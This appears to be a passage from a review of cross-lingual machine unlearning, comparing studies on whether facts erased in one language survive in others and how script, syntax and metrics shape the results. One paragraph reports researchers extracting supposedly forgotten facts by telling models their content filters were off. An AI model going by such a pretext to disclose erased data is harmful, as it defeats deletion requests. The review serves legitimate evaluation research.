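Larger models may have more to leak. Xiang and colleagues taught Google's Gemma2-9B TOFU facts in English and scored its answers for meaning, as they had with Qwen. Gemma scored 97 in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian, 31 in Turkish and 12 in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B scored no higher than 15 in any of the four languages other than English. Gemma's figures come from a single run, but the 71-point gap in German is too wide to be due to chance. If unlearning removed 80 percent on average, much more German knowledge would remain in Gemma than in Qwen.

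### When the model learned the fact in several languages

All of Skow and colleagues' figures so far come from models that learned a fact in one language. The researchers also taught the three models TOFU in six languages at once, using three different sets of six, and then unlearned the forget authors in only one of the six. They again used SimNPO with the same stopping rule.

Averaged over the nine models and every choice of source language, residual access in the other five languages was 0.82, whereas SimNPO had left 0.18 in the earlier experiment. English was the best single source language in eight of the nine models, but unlearning in English still left residual access between 0.64 and 0.77. An AI judge found that 55 percent of the answers the models wrote after English-only unlearning disclosed the fact in full, counting answers in all six languages, including English.

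One experiment averages over far more languages than the other, but the difference in their results is too large for that to be the main reason. A model taught only in English seems to answer in German by drawing on its English training, which English unlearning disrupts. Also training the model in German gives it another way to reach the answer, which English unlearning mostly doesn't affect.

Farashah and colleagues found the same thing with Aya-Expanse 8B, which they trained on TOFU in ten languages before making it unlearn two of the dataset's authors in one language. The probability of the forget-set answers fell mainly in the language of unlearning, with some transfer between pairs such as English and French. The pattern hardly differed between gradient difference, a variant of it and NPO. Correlations between the methods' full grids of results, by source and test language, ranged from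 0.77 to 0.92.

Some results that look even more dramatic add little. In the English-only experiment of Hwang and colleagues, gradient ascent left exact-match scores of 0.98 to 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian, but it also left 0.87 in English, so the model had barely unlearned the facts. Similarly, Lizzo and Heck found that most methods fail TOFU's statistical test outside the source language, but gradient ascent and several related methods also failed it in English. A method that fails in the source language cannot show how far forgetting spreads to other languages.

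The comparison of model generations is more informative. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 4, and from Mixtral to Magistral (two models from the French company Mistral), generally improved both forgetting across languages and the usefulness of the unlearned model. Better multilingual models may share more between languages, which would help both unlearning and facts to spread, so leakage could rise or fall overall.

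One experiment seems to contradict the rest. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* taught Llama 3.1 8B facts in ten languages, unlearned them in one, and found that they nearly vanished from the other nine. The facts concern real events from after the model's release, and the benchmark pairs each topic to forget with a similar one to keep. If the model is to lose facts about Hurricane Helene, for instance, it should keep comparable facts about Hurricane Milton, which struck in the same season. With NPO the exact-match scores were as follows, averaged over the ten source languages:

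| Model | Forget facts, source language | Forget facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, source language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After NPO | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Reference model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All six methods tested in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* caused too much forgetting in the other languages, where average scores fell below the reference model's. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* nevertheless describes the forgetting as incomplete, because scores stayed higher in those languages than in the source language. The methods also destroyed a lot of what the model should have kept. After NPO, the model had lost more than half of its neighbouring facts in the other languages, and its accuracy on a multilingual reading test fell from 81 to 57 percent. The retain examples were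 only in the source language, and they protected the neighbouring facts only there.

Part of the effect was specific to the forget facts, which fell to 0.03 while their neighbours stayed at 0.28. But these runs went much further than those of Skow and colleagues, who stopped once the source language had lost about 95 percent of the learned advantage. Here, NPO lowered the source-language score from 0.70 to 0.01, well below the reference score of 0.07. Hard enough unlearning in one language can therefore suppress a fact in the others, even when the model learned it in those languages, but with damage that few developers would accept. The averages also hide large leaks. Unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference left a ROUGE-L score of 0.52 in English, where the reference model averages 0.21.

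### A test that found little leakage

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, report by far the lowest figure. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU in English and unlearned two authors with four methods (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible false answers). They then translated the 40 forget questions into seven languages. After a translation check removed one translated question, the four unlearned models produced 1,116 answers, of which 33 (2.95 percent) counted as leaks. German questions led to 16 leaks, Spanish to 8, French to 5 and Chinese to 4, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions led to none.

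An answer counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. Gupta and colleagues did not check this threshold against human judgment, and they do not say whether they compared the answers with English or translated references. These omissions matter a great deal because a wrong answer can count as a leak while a correct one is missed. One forget question asks what the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti did for a living, and the reference answer is a 14-word sentence naming a florist and a game developer. In an English test, one of the unlearned models answered that they were an architect and a journalist. This is wrong, but it shares 11 of the reference's 14 words in the same order and would score about 0.8. A correct German answer might be "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaitis Vater war Florist, seine Mutter Spieleentwicklerin". It shares only "Basil", "Mahfouz" and "Florist" with the English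 reference, so it would score 0.2 and not count as a leak.

A correct answer in Arabic script would share no words with an English reference. Translated references might not have helped, because one widely used ROUGE program discards every character except Latin letters and digits. The threshold could therefore produce the zeros for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese whether or not the model retained the facts.

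Facts that never spread to other languages could produce them too. Skow and colleagues tested the same Llama model, which was the weakest of their three at carrying facts across languages. When both question and answer changed language, fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.03 on average, and just 30 percent of languages gained enough to count as having access. Spanish, French and German were among those that gained most, at 0.17 to 0.18, while Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese were all outside the top ten. That matches the order of the leaks quite well, but the three languages with the most leaks are also the three in Latin script, so the scoring problem would produce much the same pattern.

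Gupta and colleagues do not report a multilingual test of the model before unlearning, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the fine-tuned model already cleared the threshold on only 10 percent of German questions, then unlearning removed nothing in German. One hint of this is that all four methods left exactly 10 percent in German and 5 percent in Spanish, although their forget quality in English ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. Perhaps the same few questions cleared the threshold every time because their answers are easy to guess or consist mostly of names.

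The low figure does not show that the facts were gone. Gupta and colleagues also attacked the same models in English, for example by telling them that content filters were off. A judge model counted 73 to 84 percent of the answers as leaks, compared with 87.5 percent without unlearning. The judge counted too many leaks, since it accepted the architect and the journalist, but some answers reproduced the forgotten fact word for word. Most likely, English facts had hardly spread to other languages in this small model, and the score missed some of those that had.

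### Pretraining and hazardous knowledge

Apart from Choi and colleagues' sentences, all the evidence above concerns facts that researchers added by fine-tuning. Real deletion requests mostly concern what a model learned in its original training. That training data usually mentions a well-known person or a popular novel in many languages, so the experiments where models learned facts in several languages are probably the better guide, and they suggest that much of the knowledge would survive unlearning in one language. A private person mentioned on a single German web page is closer to the experiments where models learned facts in only one language.

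Few studies test this directly, for the same reasons that led researchers to invent facts. Choi and colleagues used facts from pretraining, such as Paris being the capital of France, but they report unlearning them in nine languages together, which does not isolate the effect of unlearning in one.

Farashah and colleagues came closer by testing stereotypes about nationalities, which Aya-Expanse had learned in pretraining. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of such stereotypes, into multiple-choice questions in ten languages, then trained the model in one language to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotype. They conclude, as they did for the invented authors, that the effect stayed largely in the language used for unlearning. But this training teaches the model to refuse, and the refusal may not have transferred from English to Hindi, whether or not the training weakened the stereotype itself.

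The nearest test for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, uses a harmless stand-in. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu treated chemistry exam questions as dangerous and questions from fields such as history and law as safe. They fine-tuned models on the questions in every language each model supports (seven for Llama 3.1), then unlearned 203 chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Because the experiment used three languages for unlearning, it does not show what unlearning in one language would achieve. It also used the same questions for teaching and testing. A model that loses the answers to 203 exam questions may still know enough chemistry to work them out, which is the main concern with hazardous knowledge.

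## Which languages keep the fact?

A shared script is a better guide than resource level to which languages lose the fact along with the source language, although it also fails in some tests. Researchers often suggest that low-resource languages leak most, and in Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment, unlearning in English worked less well in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Experiments with more languages give the claim only weak support.

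### The floor effect

If a model could not answer questions about Carmen Montenegro in Wolof even before unlearning, there is nothing in Wolof to leak or remove. Because of this floor effect, the ranking of languages depends on whether one measures the absolute drop in score, the relative drop or the score that remains.

All three rankings appear in one experiment by Xiang and colleagues. They trained Google's Gemma2-9B on TOFU in English, then used DPO, the refusal method, to make it unlearn two authors in English. They scored the meaning of its answers from 0 to 100.

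| Question language | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 3 | 94 | 97% |
| German | 86 | 13 | 73 | 85% |
| Russian | 47 | 7 | 40 | 85% |
| Turkish | 31 | 2 | 29 | 94% |
| Chinese | 12 | 8 | 4 | 33% |

Among the four languages other than English, German lost the most points and Turkish lost the largest share of its score. German still had the highest remaining score, so it gave a user the best chance of a correct answer. Chinese lost only a third of its score. That may be the worst leak, or its initial score of 12 may have come mostly from guessing. The published matrix has no scores for a model that never saw the facts, so we can't tell which is true.

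Skow and colleagues found that the languages that gained most from fine-tuning also lost most from unlearning. With SimNPO, the rank correlation between gain and loss was 0.71 to 0.86 in their three model families when both question and answer changed language. This was after they excluded languages with too little to lose, which left between 36 and 117 of the 173 alternatives, depending on the model. Some correlation would appear anyway because of a floor effect, since a language that gained 0.05 can hardly lose 0.30. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that unlearning spreads between languages the same way fine-tuning does, and Skow and colleagues caution that it does not show more complete forgetting.

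### Do low-resource languages leak more?

The cleanest test is to teach the model the facts in every language first, so that forgetting can be measured in each one. Farashah and colleagues did this with Aya-Expanse 8B. After fine-tuning, the model gave the correct answers a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 in all ten languages. The table shows residual access after unlearning with gradient difference, calculated from their published probabilities. The last column averages over unlearning in each of the nine other languages. Of the resource classes tested, class 5 has the most text and class 3 the least.

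| Tested language | Resource class | Residual access after English unlearning | Average over nine source languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | – | 0.50 |
| French | 5 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Japanese | 5 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Korean | 4 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Russian | 4 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Farsi | 4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
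| Hindi | 3 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The class averages show a slight trend in the expected direction, rising from 0.56 in class 5 to 0.59 in class 4 and 0.64 in class 3. But languages within a class differ more than the class averages do. Indonesian, in the lowest class, lost far more than Arabic, in the highest. Most of the trend comes from Hindi, and the forget set covers only two authors, so one or two unusual languages could produce the trend.

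A broader sample has more low-resource languages among the worst cases, as expected, since 101 of the 174 language-script pairs that Skow and colleagues tested are low-resource. For 70 unlearned models per method, they recorded which language other than the learning language kept the largest share of its learned advantage. With SimNPO, many different languages came out worst, including Kannada (spoken in southern India) for five models, North Levantine Arabic and Kamba (spoken in Kenya) for four each, and Russian and simplified Chinese for three each. Chance probably explains part of this list.

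Chance cannot explain the results for RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations. The largest leak was in Russian for 27 of the 70 models, English for 10, Arabic for 6 and simplified Chinese for 4. These are four of the world's best-documented languages, and they account for two thirds of the models, so a tester who checked only low-resource languages would have missed most of RMU's largest leaks. English leaked most mainly in Llama models that had learned and unlearned the facts in another language.

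Hwang and colleagues found no general pattern in μ²-Bench. They had models unlearn facts in four languages at once, then compared the percentage drops in high-resource and low-resource held-out languages. For the smallest forget set, two models, two sets of languages and four methods give 16 comparisons. Measured by answer probability, high-resource languages lost more in seven comparisons and low-resource languages lost more in nine. Measured by the judge's verdict on written answers, each group lost more in eight. These comparisons are not independent, since they reuse two models and a few languages, but they give no reason to expect low-resource languages to leak more.

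### Family and script

Xiang and colleagues chose their five languages to separate similarity in script from similarity in language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. The team ran every combination of learning, source and question language on Qwen2.5-7B, with five random forget sets for each.

When Qwen had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English cut its English score from 93 by 90 points and its Russian score from 15 by 9. The Russian figure is so close to the floor that it reveals little. It is more informative to ask what happens in the learning language, where the score starts high, when unlearning uses another language:

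| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Turkish | Unlearned in Russian | Unlearned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German (90) | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

For the entries off the diagonal, the 95 percent margins range from 1 to 13 points, so only the large differences are clear. Unlearning in English lowered scores by 55 points on facts learned in Turkish and 41 on facts learned in German, but by 10 on facts learned in Russian and not at all on facts learned in Chinese. General damage to the model does not explain the Turkish result, because the same unlearning lowered the Turkish score on retained authors by only 2 points.

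Xiang and colleagues conclude that language family and script both affect how far forgetting spreads, and that it spreads most between languages that share both. The evidence for script is stronger. Turkish shares the Latin script with English but is unrelated to it, and it lost at least as much as German did. The evidence for family is mainly that Russian lost more than Chinese. When the facts were in English, those losses were 9 ± 2 and 4 ± 5 points, so the margins overlap.

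Qwen showed the same pattern after learning the facts in all five languages, with no floor effect because every score started at 92 or more. Unlearning in English, German or Turkish lowered scores in the other two by 28 to 49 points. In every pair that included Russian or Chinese, the loss was between 5 and 21 points. Language family may still have had a small effect, because the losses between Russian and its relatives, English and German, were slightly larger than those between Russian and the unrelated Turkish and Chinese.

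The pattern holds less well across unlearning methods. For Gemma with DPO, English unlearning removed 91 percent of the score for facts learned in Turkish, 83 percent for German, 67 percent for Russian and 46 percent for Chinese, the same order as in Qwen. With NPO, the figures were 66, 57, 62 and 59 percent, and with gradient ascent they were all between 80 and 89 percent. Xiang and colleagues describe the three methods as broadly consistent, and forgetting spread with all of them, but the gap between languages that share English's script and those that don't nearly disappears with NPO and gradient ascent. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

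Names could be one reason script matters. "Carmen Montenegro" looks the same in an English, German or Turkish question, while Russian and Chinese translators normally respell it. A model that learns from English examples to refuse questions containing that string of letters would refuse in German and Turkish too. This would fit the μ²-Bench results, where names stay in Latin letters in every language and script has no consistent effect. Measured by probability, held-out languages in Latin script lost more than the others in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but going by the judge's verdicts, they lost more in only four. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, which would require the same questions with the names spelled both ways.

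### English is an unusually strong source

How much forgetting spreads between two languages depends on which one is used for unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered Qwen's score on what it had learned in Turkish by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered its score on what it had learned in English by 16 ± 13. Xiang and colleagues attribute this difference to training data and say that forgetting tends to spread more from English and Chinese, which have the most training data, than from the other three languages.

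Their matrix supports this for English but not for Chinese. Averaged over facts learned in the four other languages, unlearning in English lowered the score in the learning language by about 27 points. Unlearning in German lowered it by 14, Russian by 9, Chinese by 8 and Turkish by 5. If the amount of training data were the main cause, unlearning in Chinese should have lowered the score much more than unlearning in German in a model from a Chinese company.

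Unlearning with English examples removed more than half of the facts the model had learned in Turkish, even though the model scored only 11 when asked about them in English. This is probably because the model could interpret the English questions and failed mainly at writing the answers in English. When Xiang and colleagues asked in English but told the model to reply in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points. English examples could therefore affect the fact through the question. Across the 20 pairs of different languages, the gain from this instruction correlated moderately with how far unlearning spread (r = 0.50).

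Unlearning in English also carried over best to other languages in the ten-language experiment. Gradient difference in English left an average residual access of 0.49 in the nine other languages. Unlearning carried over least from Hindi, which left 0.73, and Arabic, which left 0.69 despite being in the top resource class. Greater damage to the model does not explain English's advantage. Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and found that unlearning in English raised it by an average of 0.55, the smallest increase of the ten. Unlearning in Farsi raised it the most, by 1.44.

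Claims about asymmetry between particular language pairs are less well supported. Farashah and colleagues tested a variant of gradient difference that also keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones. They report that unlearning in English left the Russian answers with 38 percent of their earlier probability, while unlearning in Russian left the English answers with 20 percent. With plain gradient difference the figures were 50 and 46 percent, and with NPO they were 84 and 85 percent, so the asymmetry was much smaller.

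Individual examples can mislead in the same way. In one, a model that had unlearned in English that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, still named the prize when asked in French. After it unlearned the fact in French, it could no longer give the answer in English either. Farashah and colleagues suggest from such cases that unlearning in a language with fewer resources may affect English more than the reverse. But in their averages for the same method, unlearning in English affected French slightly more than unlearning in French affected English. English unlearning left French at 25 percent of its earlier probability, and French unlearning left English at 33 percent.

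### Syntax

Farashah and colleagues found that similarity in grammar predicted how far forgetting would spread better than the other measures they tried. They compared the results of unlearning in one language and testing in another with distances between languages from URIEL, a database that codes properties such as word order. The correlation with syntactic distance was 0.35 to 0.40 for the three methods. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.30 for the set of speech sounds a language uses, and 0.12 to 0.17 for broader features of its sound system.

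With a correlation of 0.40, syntax accounts for only 16 percent of the variation. The small p-values, all below 0.001 for syntax, also overstate the evidence because their calculation assumes that the 90 ordered pairs are independent. The pairs come from ten languages, and each language appears in 18 of them. The analysis also does not separate syntax from script, and the two often go together, as in French, which is close to English in both.

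Japanese and Korean provide the strongest evidence that similar syntax helps unlearning carry over between languages. Both put the verb at the end, but they use different scripts, and the study assigns them to different families. Unlearning in either one left a residual access of only 0.23 to 0.27 in the other. Residual access was just as low between English and Korean, at 0.24 and 0.22, even though they have different scripts and very different word order. It was higher between English and Russian, at about 0.4 to 0.45, although those languages are related. None of the proposed similarities explains why unlearning carries over so well between English and Korean.

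Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly in the language of unlearning. This fits the results on invented authors better than those on stereotypes about nationalities. After the model was trained in English to choose "Unknown", it picked stereotyped answers less often in all the languages tested, and training in other languages often had similar effects. Its answers in Japanese shifted strongly towards "Unknown" almost regardless of which language it was trained in.

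The difference may arise because the model is trained to choose "Unknown" in multiple-choice questions, a simple habit it can apply in any language without losing any particular association. Damage to the model probably also played a part in Japanese, because its perplexity on ordinary Japanese text rose markedly whichever language was used for training. The floor effect applies here too. Before unlearning, the model chose stereotypes more often in some languages than in others, so those languages had more room to improve.

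### One language in two scripts

Turkish and Russian differ in many ways besides their alphabets. Hindi allows a tighter test of the effect of script, because people write it in both Devanagari, its own script, and Latin letters, with the same grammar and vocabulary. If syntax, language family or the amount of training text in a language determined how far forgetting spreads, forgetting should spread easily from one script to the other.

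In the test by Skow and colleagues, unlearning mostly did not carry over from one script to another. For example, unlearning Kalkidan Abera's genre with questions in Latin letters barely lowered the probability of the correct answer when the question was in Devanagari.

The pattern holds beyond this example. Skow and colleagues ran the comparison 16 times, with two model families, two methods, two random seeds and either script as the source. They tested 318 facts about 20 authors and measured how much unlearning raised the loss on the correct answer, $-\log p$, for questions in each script. The increase was larger in the script used for unlearning, by 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. A difference of 6 corresponds to a factor of about 400 in probability.

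The answers stayed in Devanagari throughout, so the models could still produce them. The training had mainly broken the link between one written form of the question and its answer. Wording within a language can also matter, though less. After a model had unlearned a fact in English about an author born in Baku, Skow and colleagues measured a probability of 0.83 for the correct name when the request began "Tell me" and 0.62 for a reordered question.

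Lizzo and Heck got a milder result with romanised Hindi and Chinese. They used UNLEARN, which removes selected directions from a model's weights instead of training on a forget loss. They scored the models with TOFU's statistical test, where a p-value above 0.1 counts as a pass.

| Unlearned in | Tested in | Llama 3 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hindi, Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| English | Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
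| Hindi, Latin letters | Hindi, Devanagari | 0.153 | 0.178 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Devanagari | 0.154 | 0.194 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin letters | 0.090 | 0.156 |

Most of the apparent advantage of Latin letters over Devanagari in Hindi existed before unlearning. Lizzo and Heck infer that Latin letters bring Hindi closer to English and help forgetting spread. The first two rows seem to show this, since both models fail the test in Devanagari and pass in Latin letters. But the test depends on the largest gap between two distributions, and the floor effect applies to that gap. For 400 questions, Llama 3's p-values of 0.040 in Devanagari and 0.174 in Latin letters correspond to gaps of about 10 and 8 percentage points. Before unlearning, the gaps were about 31 and 26 points, so English unlearning closed about 68 percent of the gap in Devanagari and 70 percent in Latin letters.

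The p-values show the same pattern for romanised Chinese. After English unlearning, Aya 23's p-value was 0.046 in Chinese characters and 0.153 in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling. Magistral failed in both scripts, with 0.021 in characters and 0.086 in pinyin. In the newer Llama 4, script made almost no difference to how far English unlearning spread to Hindi (0.085 in Devanagari and 0.095 in Latin letters).

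The larger conflict is over Hindi written in Latin letters and in Devanagari. In the third row of the table, unlearning in Latin letters worked nearly as well in Devanagari as unlearning in Devanagari itself, but Skow and colleagues found hardly any effect for Abera's genre. The Llama 4 result does not help settle this, because Lizzo and Heck report it for the same comparison as 0.285 in one table and 0.085 in two others, and only 0.285 would be a pass.

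Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. SimNPO and RMU train on particular strings of text, and tokenizers split the same sentence quite differently in Devanagari and Latin letters. UNLEARN removes directions from the weights, which can affect both spellings at once. It also did more general harm here. After English unlearning, Llama 3 kept only 69 percent of its usefulness score in Devanagari Hindi. With the more common loss-based methods, a developer who has tested Hindi in one script still has to test it in the other.

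## Does a forget set in several languages close the gap?

Unlearning in several languages can remove most of a fact if the forget set covers every language in which the model learned it. If the forget set leaves out some of those languages, much of the fact usually survives in them. In one experiment, a forget set in twenty of the wrong languages increased leakage. Each extra language also requires more translation and may do more damage to the rest of the model.

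### Translating the forget set

The obvious remedy for leakage is to translate the forget and retain sets into several source languages and train on all the versions. Xiang and colleagues write the combined loss as an average over the set $S$ of source languages:

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S}\left(F_l[\ell_{\text{forget}}] + \lambda\,R_l[\ell_{\text{retain}}]\right)$$

Here $F_l$ and $R_l$ are averages over the forget and retain examples in language $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of retention. The forget loss can be any of those described earlier, such as NPO. The retain set needs translating too, because retain examples in one language don't directly protect knowledge in the others. (Lizzo and Heck also unlearn several languages jointly, but by editing weights that the languages share.)

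With ten source languages, one pass over all the translations takes ten times as long as a pass over one language. Choi and colleagues avoid this by picking a random language for each example during training. Over many passes, each language gets about the same share of the training, and a run takes roughly as long as unlearning in one language.

Adding source languages to the forget set reduces leakage in the languages it leaves out. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts that their models had learned in six languages. With one source language, residual access in the others averaged 0.82. Across every choice of two source languages the average was 0.59, and across every choice of three it was 0.36. The 0.36 comes from a single ordering of the training data, and over five orderings the figure was 0.41. The stopping rule was the same throughout, so the fall does not come from more thorough forgetting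 in the source languages.

In this experiment, the model had learned the facts directly in the held-out languages. In other cases, the forget set covers every language in which the model learned the facts, and the held-out languages have them only through cross-lingual spread. The best evidence on such cases comes from tests of a method called LingTea.

### LingTea

Choi and colleagues designed LingTea in 2024 for models that are much better at some languages than others. It uses gradient ascent to forget, and its main novelty is in how it retains. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

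1. For the forget set, draw examples in random source languages and make their text less likely by gradient ascent.
2. For the retain set, draw examples in random source languages and train on a mixture of two losses. One rewards imitation of the original model, and the other is ordinary training on the text.

For a retain example of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the second update uses the loss

$$\ell_{\text{retain}} = \kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\theta) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

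The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from those of the original model $p_0$, averaged over the text. The weight $\kappa$ is the original model's confidence, the average probability it gave to the tokens of the text. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.6 for a French sentence and 0.1 for a Telugu one. The model then mostly imitates the original model on the French sentence but learns mostly from the text itself on the Telugu one, since imitating a model that is poor at Telugu would only preserve its mistakes.

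Real confidence values probably differ less between languages than in this example. BLOOM-3B, one of the models Choi and colleagues tested, predicted the next token correctly 37 percent of the time in English and 27 percent in low-resource languages. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its average probability for the actual next token cannot exceed its accuracy. The weight $\kappa$ would then average below 0.4 in English and below 0.3 in low-resource languages, so ordinary training would dominate in both. Choi and colleagues still found that the adaptive weight produced more forgetting in BLOOM-3B than any fixed $\kappa$ they tried. The benefit may come as much from differences between individual sentences as from differences between languages.

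Their main test used 32 sentences to forget, in ten languages. These are the results for BLOOM-3B, with memorization accuracy in percent:

| Method | Forget set: English | Forget set: other high-resource | Forget set: low-resource | Other sentences: English | Other sentences: other high-resource | Other sentences: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
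| Gradient difference | 25.5 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 25.2 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 24.9 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 26.9 |

LingTea beat gradient difference in English and the other high-resource languages but not in the low-resource ones, which the adaptive weight was meant to help. Unlearning one language at a time worked better in every language but required ten runs. However, a lower score is not always better. BLOOM had probably never memorized the sentences, so a reference model would score about 36 percent on them in English, far above LingTea's 17.8. The experiment shows that one run can make a model worse at chosen sentences in ten languages while mostly preserving its performance on other text, but not that the resulting model resembles one that never saw those sentences.

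Choi and colleagues also tested unlearning in nine languages on facts learned during pretraining. LingTea lowered BLOOM-3B's accuracy on the forget facts from 50 to 20 percent in English and from 24 to 6 percent in other high-resource languages, without lowering its accuracy on other facts. With XGLM-564M, a much smaller model, English accuracy fell only from 28 to 25 percent, while unlearning one language at a time lowered it to 5 percent. Choi and colleagues suggest sampling some languages more often than others, but did not try this. They tested only languages in the forget set, so these results don't show whether the model would also forget the facts in other languages.

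### LingTea on μ²-Bench

Two years later, Hwang and colleagues compared LingTea with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO on μ²-Bench, using the same four source languages for every method. Two models, two language settings, three forget-set sizes and seven scores gave 84 comparisons in the source languages and another 84 in the held-out languages. LingTea came first in 58 of the source-language comparisons (69 percent) and 72 of the held-out ones (86 percent).

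Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because gradient ascent and NPO ran without retain data. Every method had to keep about 90 percent of the answer probability on retained facts, and a method without retain data reaches that limit sooner. The fairer comparison is with gradient difference, which also trains on the retain set but does not imitate the original model.

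Much of LingTea's lead over gradient difference comes from forgetting more in the source languages. In four configurations, the two methods left nearly equal answer probability in those languages. In the held-out languages, they tied at 37 percent in one of these configurations, and LingTea was lower by about 1, 3 and 7 points in the others. One result does suggest a real advantage for LingTea. For Gemma3-12B in setting 2 with the smallest forget set, it left more probability than gradient difference in the source languages (54 percent against 45) but much less in the held-out ones (17 against 30). Even there, the judge accepted almost the same share of held-out answers, 54 percent for LingTea and 56 percent for gradient difference.

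A method can also rank first while removing very little. The next table gives the share of accepted answers that remained after LingTea, calculated as the judge's acceptance rate after unlearning divided by the rate before.

| Model and setting | Forget set | Surviving in source languages | Surviving in held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, setting 1 | 1% | 92% | 95% |
| | 3% | 92% | 89% |
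| | 5% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma3-12B, setting 2 | 1% | 79% | 69% |
| | 3% | 97% | 94% |
| | 5% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, setting 1 | 1% | 43% | 42% |
| | 3% | 35% | 39% |
| | 5% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, setting 2 | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| | 3% | 5% | 17% |
| | 5% | 48% | 64% |

The two columns are close in most rows. The largest differences are for Qwen in setting 2, probably in part because of correct guesses. Only about a quarter of Qwen's held-out answers were right before unlearning, and guessing alone would get about 10 percent right. So when the forget set covers every source language, forgetting carries over fairly well to languages where the model knows the fact only because it spread from the source languages. The bigger problem on this benchmark is that the method often failed even in the source languages. It changed few of Gemma's answers in either group.

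Unlearning in several languages works less well as the forget set grows. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues used NPO to make Llama 3.1 unlearn 2, 6 or 10 of 200 invented people in eight languages. As the number of people rose, the separability score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 to 0.65 in the source languages and from 0.70 to 0.59 to 0.51 in the two held-out languages. A score of 0.5 means that forgotten and retained facts look alike. Choi and colleagues also found unlearning harder with up to four times as many sentences, and splitting the sentences into successive batches did not help. They point out that the number of examples to forget grows with the number of languages, so four times as many sentences in ten languages means forty times as many examples as the original set in one language.

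Forgetting was also uneven between source languages. With six people to forget, a fact that Llama 3.1 got wrong in English survived in another source language 17 percent of the time on average, compared with 44 percent for a fact it got wrong in Hebrew or Tamil. After unlearning in all eight languages, a wrong answer in English was therefore a better sign of removal than a wrong answer in Hebrew. This would not hold after unlearning in English alone, because the answer then disappears from English first.

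### Two mixtures with opposite results

Lu and Koehn tested two kinds of mixed forget set on the models they had trained on false news in a single language. For the first, they chose twenty languages that the original experiment had not used, from Spanish and Japanese to Kamba and Tigrinya. They translated each forget article into one of the twenty at random and doubled the number of articles.

False answers fell in the three mixture languages that were checked, but rose in languages outside the mixture. They increased by 30 percent in English and 25 percent in high-resource languages, and more than doubled in low-resource languages, with an increase of 117 percent.

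The second mixture, half English and half the language of the planted news, removed nearly all false answers in all nine question languages and did less harm than unlearning in either language alone. Accuracy on the school mathematics and science questions stayed at 92 percent in English and 30 percent in Hausa, and fell only from 77 to 75 percent in Chinese.

Lu and Koehn think the twenty-language mixture pushed the false information from some languages into others. In their view, gradient ascent leads to shortcuts that stop a model from producing the information in one language without removing it. The mixture had only one or two articles per story in each language, so learning to avoid certain Hindi or Spanish wording may have been easier than forgetting the claim.

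The retain articles may have contributed. They covered the same 100 stories and apparently stayed in English, so training on them could have strengthened the model's memory of a story while no English example penalized its false detail. This would also fit the 11 percent rise in English after unlearning only in the planted language, but it explains the larger rise in low-resource languages less well. Lu and Koehn did not test either explanation.

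Which languages were included mattered more than how many. The successful mixture contained English, through which much of the false news seems to spread, and the language in which the model had learned it, which was not among the twenty. In the experiment by Skow and colleagues, where adding languages helped steadily, the model had learned the material in every source language.

### Does the developer know the learning language?

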